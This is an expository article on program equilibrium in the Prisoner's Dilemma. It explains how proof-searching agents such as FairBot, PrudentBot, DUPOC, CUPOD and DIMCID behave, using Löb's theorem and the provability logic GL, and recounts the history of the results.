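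Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching to a different program. If one player submits FairBot, the other gets 2 by also submitting FairBot. A different program gets 2 if FairBot cooperates with it, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return, and at most 1 if FairBot defects.

FairBot can be exploited if it searches for proofs in an unsound system. PA+¬Con(PA), for example, is consistent if PA is, but its extra axiom is false. Suppose a FairBot uses this system and its opponent cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. The extra axiom states that PA is inconsistent, which implies that PA proves 0 = 1. The system therefore proves that the opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates. But PA does not prove 0 = 1, so the opponent defects and FairBot gets 0. This FairBot and the PA+1 version do cooperate with each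 other, so the ability to cooperate with other FairBots doesn't guarantee safety from exploitation. If the system is inconsistent, it proves everything and, as Oesterheld notes, a FairBot that uses it cooperates with every opponent, including DefectBot.

Another program of FairBot's type is both unexploitable and able to cooperate with itself. This variant, described in the comments on the forum post *Is there only one FairBot?*, cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Two copies of it cooperate by Löb's theorem. It is unexploitable because PA is sound. Whenever the variant cooperates, soundness implies that PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and applying soundness again implies that the opponent cooperates.

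### FairBot against simpler programs

FairBot finds a short proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates too. It defects against DefectBot, because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text differs from its own, so FairBot defects too.

| Opponent | Opponent's move | FairBot's move | FairBot's payoff | Best payoff any program can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
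| FairBot | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | C | C | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | D | D | 1 | 2 |

To get 2 against CliqueBot, a player would have to submit an exact copy of it. Against CooperateBot, any program that defects gets 3.

Against DefectBot, a real FairBot program with no limit on proof length would search forever and never return D. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, avoid this by giving their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given sentence is provable. A real program also makes the same moves as FairBot with the oracle if an endless run counts as defection. Two FairBots playing each other need neither the oracle nor this rule, because the proofs they are looking for exist and both searches end.

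They would still take far too long. In the discussion of *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev guessed that the proof might have a length of about 10,000, which would mean checking some 2^10,000 candidates. A commenter estimated that brute force could reach a length of about 50 on a home computer and 500 on a computer the size of the universe. These were rough guesses, and a cleverer search could be much faster. When proof length is limited, the argument from Löb's theorem must account for the length of each proof.

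### Cooperating with CooperateBot

FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever its opponent does. FairBot gets 2 when it could safely get 3 by defecting.

Some people might see it as a virtue that FairBot doesn't take advantage of a program that trusts it. Barasz and colleagues reply that it is too tempting to think of these programs as people. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it doesn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus acts as CooperateBot. Yet nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. Patrick LaVictoire, one of the paper's authors, made the same point when he announced the preprint on LessWrong, saying that an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on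 it.

This reply works only if the player doesn't care about CooperateBot's welfare. Someone who does care may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting CooperateBot, but then the payoffs are different and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. The reply also doesn't apply to an opponent that can predict the player's move and respond to it. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a virus that could do this would be worth negotiating with. They designed PrudentBot to defect against CooperateBot while cooperating with FairBot.

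### How the result came about

Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, began his 2010 post with two puzzles. In the easier one, a program returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. This is Henkin's question written as a program, and the program returns 1. In the harder one, two programs each search for a proof that they will both return the same value, and return 1 if they find it. Slepnev was formalising a strategy that Yudkowsky had proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 1 standing for cooperation. He thought the two programs would cooperate, but warned that he had been studying the logic for only four days.

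A reader asked what such a program would do against an opponent that always defects. If the program also defects, the two moves match. It could then seemingly prove that they match and therefore cooperate, contradicting the assumption that it defects. Slepnev answered that the argument that the program defects assumes its proof checker is correct. People outside the system can assume this, but the program cannot prove it.

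Without a length limit, Slepnev's program makes the same moves as FairBot. Let Q be "the opponent cooperates". FairBot cooperates if □Q holds, while Slepnev's program cooperates if it is provable that its own move matches the opponent's. FairBot's rule also satisfies Slepnev's condition. If Q is provable, then so are □Q and □Q ↔ Q. Conversely, if □Q ↔ Q is provable, then Q is provable by the internal form of Löb's theorem. By a uniqueness theorem of provability logic, no other rule satisfies the condition.

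In May 2012 Slepnev posted *Loebian cooperation version 2*, which describes a program that cooperates with any sufficiently similar implementation of the same algorithm, even if the coding style or comments differ. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself to an unpublished draft by Slepnev.

*Robust Cooperation* (2014), a history by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how several people developed the idea. In 2012 LaVictoire, a postdoctoral mathematician, designed an agent called Masquerade while trying to formalise a decision theory of Yudkowsky's. Slepnev found that Löb's theorem caused a fatal flaw in it. LaVictoire repaired the flaw by having the agent use a series of formal systems, and he presented Masquerade at a MIRI workshop in April 2013. The participants tried to improve it, which led to a general class of agents based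 on provability logic. Near the end of the workshop, Paul Christiano came up with PrudentBot.

LaVictoire posted a draft of the joint paper on LessWrong in June 2013. That December, Benja Fallenstein noticed that the draft didn't adequately show that two such agents' moves depend only on the logical formulas describing them, and supplied the missing steps. The revised paper by Barasz and colleagues appeared in January 2014. LaVictoire and colleagues presented another version at an AAAI-14 workshop. MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) calls this version "essentially a shortened version" of the January paper. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof assistant Lean to check a proof that FairBots with a length limit also cooperate.

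## Why reading the code does not reveal the outcome

Critch and colleagues study a version of FairBot that is a real program, because it searches only through proofs up to length k, its proof budget. They call it DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

```
DUPOC(k)(X):
    if some text of at most k symbols proves "X(DUPOC(k)) = C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

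Against a simple opponent such as DefectBot or CooperateBot, we can first work out whether the statement in quotation marks is true and then whether the search finds a proof of it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this method fails when DUPOC(k) plays a copy of itself. Let P be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy. P is true only if the search succeeds, and the search is for a proof of P. We therefore can't judge whether P is true before we know how the search ends. The code tells us only that

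P ↔ □ₖP.

This equivalence is consistent with two outcomes. Either a proof of P exists, and both programs find it and cooperate, or no proof exists and both defect. Nothing in the code seems to favour either outcome, but a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that, when k is large, a proof of P exists and both programs cooperate.

### What audiences predicted

At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty how this match would turn out. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, around 95% predicted that the search would find nothing and the programs would defect.

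Critch and colleagues report this informal poll in a footnote, with round numbers, and don't say how they collected the answers or how many people already knew Löb's theorem. Answers from people who had just discussed the question together were also not independent. The 95% is therefore a rough figure, but the mistake is clearly common among people who read code for a living.

### Three mistaken lines of reasoning

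According to Critch and colleagues, almost everyone who guessed wrong had reasoned in one of three ways.

We can't predict what DUPOC(k) does at a large budget k by working up from smaller budgets, as game theorists analyse a repeated game by starting from its last round. DUPOC(10) defects against its copy because the statement that the copy cooperates is itself more than ten characters long, so no proof of it fits into ten characters. But DUPOC(11) searches for a proof about DUPOC(11), not about DUPOC(10), so the result for one budget doesn't carry over to the next. Extending the pattern would also give the wrong answer, because the programs defect when k is small and cooperate when k is large. A short proof can exist even if we have no idea how to look for it, so some people are wrong to conclude from the failure of this method that the problem is intractable and the programs must defect.

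DUPOC(k) is deterministic and its search always ends, so it returns one particular move. Even if both accounts are consistent, it doesn't follow that either outcome is possible, because we can't choose whether □ₖP is true. PA's axioms and rules determine whether some text of at most k symbols proves P, just as the rules of arithmetic determine whether 1,001 is a prime number. Only one of the two accounts can be right about whether such a proof exists.

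People who read the code most often expect something like a stack overflow, the error that occurs when a program keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory. A proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates would apparently have to show that DUPOC(k) finds a proof that DUPOC(k) finds a proof, and so on forever. No such proof would fit in k symbols, so the search would fail.

This argument works for programs that run each other's code, which do go on forever. But DUPOC(k) never runs its opponent. It passes a finite list of texts to a proof checker, one at a time, so there is no growing stack of calls. The proof it finds doesn't retrace the search either. As with FairBot, it uses the self-referential sentence Ψ in place of the endless nesting. Ψ doesn't appear in either program's code. Critch and colleagues concede that the proof may be unsatisfying, because Ψ is abstract and hard to relate to the programs.

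People who extrapolate from small search budgets or expect a stack overflow predict that a program will make its default move, the move it makes when its search fails. We can test that prediction on a program with the opposite default.

### CUPOD, which looks kinder

CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DUPOC(k) with cooperation and defection swapped. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

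CUPOD(k) never exploits its opponent. It defects only when it finds a proof that the opponent defects, and since PA is sound, the opponent does defect. DUPOC(k) is more defensive, in that no opponent can exploit it. Critch and colleagues report that many readers therefore expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than DUPOC.

The outcome also depends on the size of the budget. CUPOD(10) cooperates even with DefectBot, because a proof that DefectBot defects takes more than ten characters. CUPOD(10⁹) finds such a proof and defects. A billion characters would fill about 200,000 pages, while Critch and colleagues think a hardworking undergraduate could write out this proof by hand.

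Now suppose that CUPOD(k) plays a copy of itself, and let Q be the statement that it defects.

1. ⊢ Q ↔ □ₖQ, from the code. CUPOD(k) defects exactly when it finds a proof that its copy defects.
2. ⊢ □ₖQ → Q, which is one direction of line 1.
3. For large k, PA has a proof of Q with at most k symbols, by the version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs.
4. Both programs find a proof of Q, so both defect.

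Two CUPODs defect against each other and get 1 each. Anyone who reasons up from small budgets or expects a stack overflow will instead predict cooperation, their default. The derivation is the same as for DUPOC, with defection in place of cooperation. Löb's theorem applies to any statement that PA can show to be self-fulfilling, including one that describes a bad outcome for both players.

| Two copies of | Move if the search fails | Outcome for very small k | Outcome for large k |
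|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) | Defect | Both defect, 1 each | Both cooperate, 2 each |
| CUPOD(k) | Cooperate | Both cooperate, 2 each | Both defect, 1 each |

A larger proof budget helps a pair of DUPOCs and harms a pair of CUPODs. Two CUPODs with tiny budgets cooperate only because they can't prove anything about each other.

Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations might be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well, but each would defect once it could confidently predict that the other would. If they open their records to each other, a prediction of defection could cause the defection it predicts. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to become more transparent to adopt DUPOC-like policies first. The comparison with institutions is an analogy, since the theorem is about programs that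 check every text up to a very large length, and no organisation makes decisions that way.

### DIMCID and a wrong answer in print

A mistake in the same paper shows how unreliable a direct reading of the code can be. The mistake is about another program, DIMCID(k), which is meant to pre-empt exploitation. Its name is short for "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent".

```
DIMCID(k)(X):
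    if some text of at most k symbols proves
       "if DIMCID(k)(X) = C, then X(DIMCID(k)) = D":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Critch and colleagues asked readers what happens when DIMCID(k) plays CooperateBot. They marked the exercise "easy" and gave the answer as mutual cooperation without explaining why, but the reasoning seems obvious. CooperateBot always cooperates, so DIMCID's cooperation can't lead CooperateBot to defect. DIMCID should therefore find no proof that it does, and should cooperate.

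Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID(k) defects against every program, including CooperateBot, once k is large enough. Let p be the statement "DIMCID(k) defects against X" and let q be "X defects against DIMCID(k)". DIMCID(k) searches for a proof of "if not p, then q". This is equivalent to "p or q", because each statement is false only when p and q are both false.

1. ⊢ p ↔ □ₖ(p or q), from the code. DIMCID defects exactly when it finds a proof of "p or q".
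2. ⊢ p → (p or q), by elementary logic.
3. ⊢ □ₖ⸝₂p → □ₖ(p or q), for large k. Here □ₖ⸝₂ means that the proof has at most k/2 symbols. Given a proof of p, adding a few symbols turns it into a proof of "p or q".
4. ⊢ □ₖ⸝₂p → p, from lines 1 and 3. If there is a proof of p of this length, DIMCID defects.
5. ⊢ p, for large k, by the version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues write k for both lengths in their printed proof. Limiting the proof of p to k/2 symbols leaves room for the extra symbols in line 3. Critch and colleagues use the same limit in similar proofs.

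DIMCID defects when it finds a proof of "p or q", and a proof that DIMCID defects needs little added to become a proof of "p or q", so its defection is self-fulfilling. The argument does not use the statement q, so the result holds whatever the opponent does.

The obvious reading is wrong because it takes "if" and "then" in their ordinary sense. In ordinary speech, "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" is a claim about what cooperating would lead to. In PA, an if-then statement is true whenever its first part is false, and DIMCID makes the first part false by defecting. Against CooperateBot, PA can prove that q is false, so proving "p or q" is equivalent to proving p. DIMCID is then in effect searching for a proof that it will itself defect, just as CUPOD does against its copy. DIMCID was designed to prevent exploitation, but here it exploits a harmless opponent, getting 3 while CooperateBot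 gets 0.

How large k must be can depend on the opponent, so the theorem doesn't provide a single DIMCID(k) that defects against all programs. Duclaux and colleagues nevertheless describe DIMCID as equivalent in behaviour to DefectBot. Checking proofs matters in this field, where an exercise marked "easy" had the wrong answer, and they report that they have checked their results in Lean.

Critch and colleagues came close to the correct result. They proved that DIMCID(k) and its opponent both defect when the opponent is CUPOD(k) or another copy of DIMCID(k), by showing that the statement "both programs defect" is self-fulfilling. Those theorems still hold, but Critch and colleagues overlooked that the statement "DIMCID(k) defects" is self-fulfilling regardless of the opponent.

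The correction also solves one of their open problems, the match between DUPOC(k) and DIMCID(k), which they had found difficult because one program's proof search might succeed while the other's failed. DIMCID defects when k is large, so the statement that it cooperates is false and has no proof. DUPOC therefore defects too.

The program CIMCIC(k), "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent", looks similar to DIMCID but does not cooperate with everyone. It cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Its cooperation makes the first part of that statement true, so the statement is true only if the opponent cooperates too. CIMCIC is therefore unexploitable, and it defects against DefectBot. DIMCID's defection, by contrast, makes the first part of its own statement false, so that statement is true whatever the opponent does.

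### "I am true" and "I am provable"

These programs are hard to read because "there is a proof that I cooperate" looks much like "I cooperate". The self-referential sentences "this sentence is provable" and "this sentence is true" differ in the same way.

A sentence that amounts to "I am true" is called a truth-teller. We can suppose that it is true or that it is false without contradiction. No formula of PA defines truth for all of PA's sentences, but some formulas define it for limited classes of them. If T is one of these formulas, then PA proves T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A in its class. Halbach (2021) points out in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic* that both 0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0 meet this condition. So we can't tell whether a sentence is true just from knowing that it is equivalent to the claim that it is true. Halbach adds that some truth-tellers in PA are provable and others refutable,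 depending on details such as the exact truth formula.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves that a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so that the sentence amounts to "I am provable", then PA proves the sentence. The equivalence must be provable in PA, not just true. For example, 0 ≠ 0 is equivalent to its own provability, since it is false and PA, being sound, doesn't prove it. But PA can't prove that equivalence, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency.

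This explains why both accounts of the match between two DUPOCs look consistent. If we knew only that P ↔ □ₖP was true, we couldn't tell whether P was true, like 0 = 0, or false, like 0 ≠ 0. But PA can prove the equivalence from DUPOC's code, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of P that isn't written in the code itself.

The truth-teller also has a corresponding program, which runs its opponent's code and then makes the same move. When it plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with its code, and in practice neither program ever halts. DUPOC searches for a proof of its opponent's move instead of running the opponent, which gives the match a definite outcome.

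*On a fallacy concerning I-am-unprovable sentences* (2023) uses the term "self-fulfilling" for a property that every sentence has if it attributes that property to itself. Provability is one example. Another is decidability, meaning that the system either proves the sentence or refutes it. Let R be a sentence that amounts to "I am decidable", so that

⊢ R ↔ (□R or □¬R).

R states that PA either proves or refutes R, but reading R does not show which. If PA proves R, then R is true. PA can verify this implication, so it proves □R → R, and by Löb's theorem it proves R.

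The same paper warns that a proof of an "I am provable" sentence doesn't establish that the sentence is true without further information, such as that the system is sound. Programs like DUPOC supply some of this information because they act on the proofs they find. If a proof of P exists within the budget, DUPOC(k) cooperates, which makes P true.

### How "provable" is written

Löb's theorem settles the "I am provable" sentence only if the formula for provability meets the derivability conditions. Kreisel's 1953 reply to Henkin depended on formulas that fail these conditions, such as "x is provable and x ≠ t", with t chosen so that PA refutes the sentence that applies the formula to itself. If the formula is instead "x is provable or x = t", with t chosen in the same way, the resulting sentence is provable because t = t.

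Halbach shows that the outcome in this example depends not only on the strange formula, which discussion had focused on for decades, but also on how one makes the sentence refer to itself. Suppose we apply the diagonal lemma in the standard way to the same formula, "x is provable and x ≠ t". This gives a new sentence, whose number s is different from t. PA proves that s ≠ t, so it also proves that the new sentence is equivalent to its own provability in the ordinary sense. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the new sentence. Both sentences attribute the same property to themselves, but PA proves the new one and refutes the original.

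Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023), in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, regard the refutable sentence as accidental self-reference. The number t was already part of the formula and just "happens" to be the number of the right sentence. They propose conditions on the construction and the coding that rule out such accidents. They also show that a change to the coding alone can turn an ordinary provability formula into one with a refutable "I am provable" sentence, and they do this by changing the code number of a single sentence.

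Using the standard construction doesn't remove every exception. Halbach reports that Visser found a provability formula for which even the standard construction gives a refutable sentence, and that Picollo found one for which the sentence is neither provable nor refutable. Halbach and Visser, in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, conclude that the properties of such sentences depend on the coding, the formula and how one obtains the fixed point. But if the formula satisfies the derivability conditions, all its fixed points are equivalent and these exceptions don't arise.

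We can build a program that works like Kreisel's example by adding one exception to DUPOC(k)'s proof checker, so that it rejects any proof of the sentence "this modified program cooperates with a copy of itself". The program can refer to its own code by the same method as before.

Two copies of the modified program defect, because neither checker will accept a proof that the other cooperates. The sentence in the exception is therefore false, and since PA is sound, PA does not prove it. The exception therefore never rejects a genuine proof, so the modified checker and the original give the same verdict on every text and every sentence.

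Yet for large k, two copies of the original program cooperate, while two copies of the modified one defect. We couldn't tell which program we had even from a complete list of what the checker accepts and rejects. The outcome depends on how the checker is written, because that determines what PA can prove about it.

### Why this is not undecidability

No program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will end. The same is true of many other questions about what programs do. This might seem to explain why DUPOC's behaviour is so hard to predict.

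Undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, but we may still be able to work out what a particular program does. DUPOC(k) always halts, so in principle we could learn the outcome of any match between two DUPOCs by running them. Duclaux and colleagues note that the search in their own programs is finite but far too long to carry out, so they prove what the programs do instead of running them.

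Critch and colleagues, for example, ask what two CUPODs do when k = 10¹². Their code uses an alphabet of 100 characters, so the number of texts of that length is 1 followed by two trillion zeros. Checking them all would take an enormous amount of work, but the outcome is still decidable. Critch and colleagues also observe that almost all of this work is avoidable, since if two DUPOCs happened to try the proof of their own cooperation first, both searches would end in a tiny fraction of a second.

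The outcome is hard to see even though it has a fairly short proof, because the proof doesn't follow the program's steps. Someone who knows Löb's theorem needs only to notice that PA proves □ₖP → P. For unlimited proof searches, Barasz and colleagues found a large class of programs for which an algorithm can always determine the outcome of a match.

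## Computing outcomes with provability logic, and PrudentBot

Each match so far has needed a separate argument, which meant finding a suitable sentence P and showing that PA proves □P → P. Barasz and colleagues replaced these arguments with a calculation that works for a large class of programs whose proof searches have no length limit. One writes down the condition under which each program cooperates, fills in a small table, and reads the outcome from the end of the table. The calculation uses a logic much simpler than PA, with no numbers or programs in it.

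### The logic GL

GL, short for Gödel–Löb, is a modal logic, which means that it extends ordinary logic with an operator like □. Its formulas contain letters such as p and q, which stand for arbitrary sentences, along with ⊤ for a tautology, ⊥ for a contradiction, the usual connectives, and □. The axioms are:

1. every tautology of ordinary logic, such as "p or not p";
2. □(p → q) → (□p → □q);
3. □(□p → p) → □p.

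GL has two rules of inference. One is modus ponens, and the other says that if GL proves A, it also proves □A.

The rule for □ is the first derivability condition, axiom 2 is the second, and axiom 3 is the internal form of Löb's theorem. De Jongh found that the third derivability condition follows from the axioms and rules, so it needs no axiom of its own.

Suppose we replace the letters in a formula with sentences of PA and read □ as "PA proves". If GL proves the formula, then PA proves the resulting sentence, whichever sentences we chose, because PA proves GL's axioms and obeys its rules. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, that GL proves a formula if PA proves every sentence we can get from it in this way. GL therefore contains every general law about provability that PA can prove. It doesn't contain □p → p, for example, because PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it proves.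 *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a version of Solovay's proof that the proof assistant Lean has checked.

An algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula, whereas no algorithm can do this for PA. But GL can express much less than PA. Arbital's *Modal combat*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, notes that GL has no quantifiers, so it can't express statements about all programs. For example, GL can't describe an agent that cooperates only after proving that its opponent is unexploitable, because that property concerns every possible opponent. Barasz and colleagues list the study of such agents as an open problem.

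### Modal agents

FairBot cooperates exactly when □p is true, where p is the statement that its opponent cooperates with it. A modal agent is an agent whose moves follow from a GL formula in this way. In full, X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ and a finite list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C).

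So X's move depends on what Z does against X, and possibly against the agents in the list. Every letter in φ must be inside a □, so X can respond to a proof about Z's move but not directly to the move itself.

Barasz and colleagues make "simpler" precise by giving each agent a rank. An agent of rank 0 uses only its opponent's move against it. An agent of rank 1 can also use the opponent's moves against agents of rank 0, and so on. This ranking prevents two agents from referring to each other in a circle. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, whose formulas are ⊤, ⊥ and □p respectively, all have rank 0.

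If PA proves that two opponents make the same moves against everyone, a modal agent makes the same move against both, even if their source code differs, because the opponent's source code doesn't appear in the agent's formula. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, since it cooperates with an exact copy of itself but defects against a copy with an extra comment.

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to games with more than two actions. The agent then has several formulas, and GL must prove that exactly one is true. But Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems, and that their methods don't solve these problems.

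### Why each match has one answer

If programs respond directly to each other's moves, a match may have no definite outcome. Two programs that copy each other can both cooperate or both defect, and either outcome is consistent, as with the truth-teller's program. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves is consistent. Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge proposed a system in which programs respond to each other's output, and Barasz and colleagues object that it has both problems in many interesting cases.

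Modal agents avoid both problems because every letter in their formulas is inside a □. If φ(p) is a formula of this kind, then p ↔ φ(p) has a solution that doesn't contain p, and PA proves that any two solutions are equivalent. For example, the solution of p ↔ □p is ⊤, which is Löb's answer to Henkin's question. The solution of p ↔ ¬□p is ¬□⊥, so every sentence that amounts to "I am not provable" is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

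To solve a match, we can substitute one agent's formula into the other's. For two FairBots, let a be the statement that the first cooperates and b the statement that the second does. Their code gives a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, so a ↔ □□a, and the only solution is ⊤. If an agent has a higher rank, we first solve the matches against the simpler agents in its definition and then insert the results. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* remarks that describing the programs in GL is enough to determine what they do.

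### Computing a match level by level

There is also a way to find the answer without algebra. Imagine a chain of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give every statement a truth value at each level. "And", "or", "not" and "if" work as usual within a level. For □, the rule is:

□φ is true at a level exactly when φ is true at all lower levels.

Level 0 has no lower levels, so every statement of the form □A is true there, even □⊥. At level 1, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at level 0.

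We start at level 0 and work upwards. The agents' formulas mention moves only inside □, so the moves at any level depend only on the levels below it, which we have already filled in. This leaves no choice at any level, so there is only one answer.

The statement □φ is true at level 0. If φ is false at some level, □φ is false at all higher levels, so □φ changes its truth value at most once. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this fact to show that the agents' moves change only finitely often. We can stop computing levels when two neighbouring ones agree on every statement that begins with □, including those nested inside others, because all later levels are then the same.

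The move that eventually stays constant is the one the agent really makes. To see why, compare the levels with what different systems can prove. At level 0 every sentence counts as provable, as if PA were inconsistent. PA is in fact consistent but can't prove it, so it can't rule out level 0. For statements about the moves of modal agents:

- PA proves exactly those that are true at every level.
- PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, proves exactly those that are true from level 1 on.
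- PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, proves exactly those that are true from level 2 on, and the pattern continues.

All these systems are sound if PA is. For instance, if an agent cooperates from level 5 on, PA+5 proves that it cooperates, so it does.

Here is the table for two FairBots. Each cooperates at a level if the other cooperates at all lower levels.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
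|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot₁ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot₂ | C | C | C | C |

At level 0 both FairBots cooperate, because there are no lower levels. At every higher level, each cooperates because the other did at all the levels below. Since they cooperate at every level, PA proves that they cooperate, which agrees with the argument from Löb's theorem.

Against DefectBot, FairBot's move changes once.

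| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| DefectBot | D | D | D | D |

FairBot defects from level 1 on because DefectBot defects at level 0, so the real outcome is mutual defection. FairBot cooperates only at level 0, which is why PA can't prove that it defects here, while PA+1 can. Arbital gives the same result as a formula, showing that "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot" is equivalent to □⊥, which is false but can't be refuted in PA.

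The first column also shows why two FairBots cooperate while two CUPODs with unlimited searches defect. Every □ is true at level 0, so FairBot starts with C and CUPOD with D, and each pair repeats its first move at every later level.

Barasz and colleagues checked the results of their 2014 paper with a computer program that two of them wrote. In 2026, A. M. Berns released ModalAgents, a Lean library that, according to Duclaux and colleagues, formalises the paper's modal agents with unbounded provability. It therefore doesn't deal with proof lengths, and it has no evaluator, which Duclaux and colleagues' own library uses to define what a program does when it runs.

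### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, where it could safely get 3 by defecting. To fix this, an agent must tell CooperateBot apart from opponents whose cooperation depends on the agent's. PrudentBot does this by testing how the opponent plays against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, whereas FairBot doesn't.

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
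       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot.

PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that the sentence follows from ¬□⊥. So for every opponent X, PrudentBot cooperates exactly when these two formulas are both true:

- □(X(PrudentBot) = C)
- □(¬□⊥ → X(DefectBot) = D)

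PrudentBot is a modal agent of rank 1 because it refers to DefectBot. We can call the two formulas the cooperation test and the DefectBot test.

The opponent X passes the cooperation test at a level if it cooperates with PrudentBot at all lower levels. It passes the DefectBot test at a level if it defects against DefectBot at all lower levels except level 0. Level 0 doesn't matter for this test because ¬□⊥ is false there, so the implication is true whatever X does.

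The next table gives the moves at levels 0, 1 and 2, in that order. From level 2 on they stay the same.

| Opponent | Its moves against DefectBot | PrudentBot's moves against it | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C, C | C, C, D | 3 |
| DefectBot | D, D, D | C, D, D | 1 |
| FairBot | C, D, D | C, C, C | 2 |
| PrudentBot | C, D, D | C, C, C | 2 |

CooperateBot always passes the cooperation test. It also passes the DefectBot test at levels 0 and 1, because that test covers only lower levels and excludes level 0, so there is nothing to check. From level 2 up, the test includes level 1, where CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so CooperateBot fails and PrudentBot defects. PA+2 therefore proves that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

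DefectBot defects at level 0, so it fails the cooperation test at level 1. PrudentBot, like FairBot, therefore cooperates with DefectBot only at level 0.

FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, so it passes the DefectBot test at every level. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, and FairBot follows the same rule toward PrudentBot. They act as two FairBots would, and both cooperate at every level.

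PrudentBot's result against itself depends on its moves against DefectBot, which are in the table's second row. These moves are C, D, D, the same as FairBot's, so PrudentBot passes its own DefectBot test at every level. Each copy then cooperates if PA proves that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

### Why the DefectBot test uses a stronger system

Let PlainPrudentBot be the variant of PrudentBot that uses PA for both tests. Its DefectBot test is □(X(DefectBot) = D), which, unlike PrudentBot's, includes level 0.

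| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlainPrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PlainPrudentBot against a copy of itself | C | D | D | D |

PlainPrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0, so from level 1 on it fails its own DefectBot test. Two copies therefore defect against each other and get 1 each. PlainPrudentBot does defect against DefectBot, but PA can't prove this, just as it can't prove that FairBot does.

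PlainPrudentBot defects against every modal agent. At level 0 every □ is true, so a modal agent makes the same move against all opponents. Passing both of PlainPrudentBot's tests would require the agent to cooperate with PlainPrudentBot and defect against DefectBot at level 0. It cannot do both, so it fails at least one test from level 1 on.

Using PA+1 for both tests doesn't help either. The cooperation test then also leaves out level 0, so the agent cooperates with DefectBot at levels 0 and 1. Its DefectBot test covers level 1, where a copy of it cooperates with DefectBot, so the copy fails the test from level 2 on. Barasz and colleagues therefore require the DefectBot test to use a stronger system than the cooperation test.

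An even stronger system for the DefectBot test lets the agent cooperate with more opponents. One example is the variant of FairBot that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Against DefectBot, this variant cooperates at levels 0 and 1 and defects at every higher level. PrudentBot's test includes level 1, so PrudentBot defects against the variant and both players get 1. If the test uses PA+2 instead, it excludes level 1 as well, and both players cooperate. The agent remains unexploitable because its cooperation test hasn't changed, and it still defects against CooperateBot.

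The same example shows that PrudentBot can do worse than FairBot. FairBot and the variant with two boxes cooperate with each other at every level, so FairBot gets 2 where PrudentBot gets 1. Arbital describes PrudentBot as dominating FairBot, which would mean that it never does worse, but that is true for the four opponents in the table above and not in general.

### Agents that never consult a third party

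Barasz and colleagues find it "a bit clunky" that PrudentBot's definition mentions DefectBot, and ask whether a modal agent of rank 0, which decides using only what its opponent does against it, could do as well. They prove that no such agent can both reach mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot.

Suppose X has rank 0 and reaches mutual cooperation with FairBot.

1. FairBot cooperates with X, so PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
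2. PA can verify that proof, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
3. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X, from CooperateBot's code.
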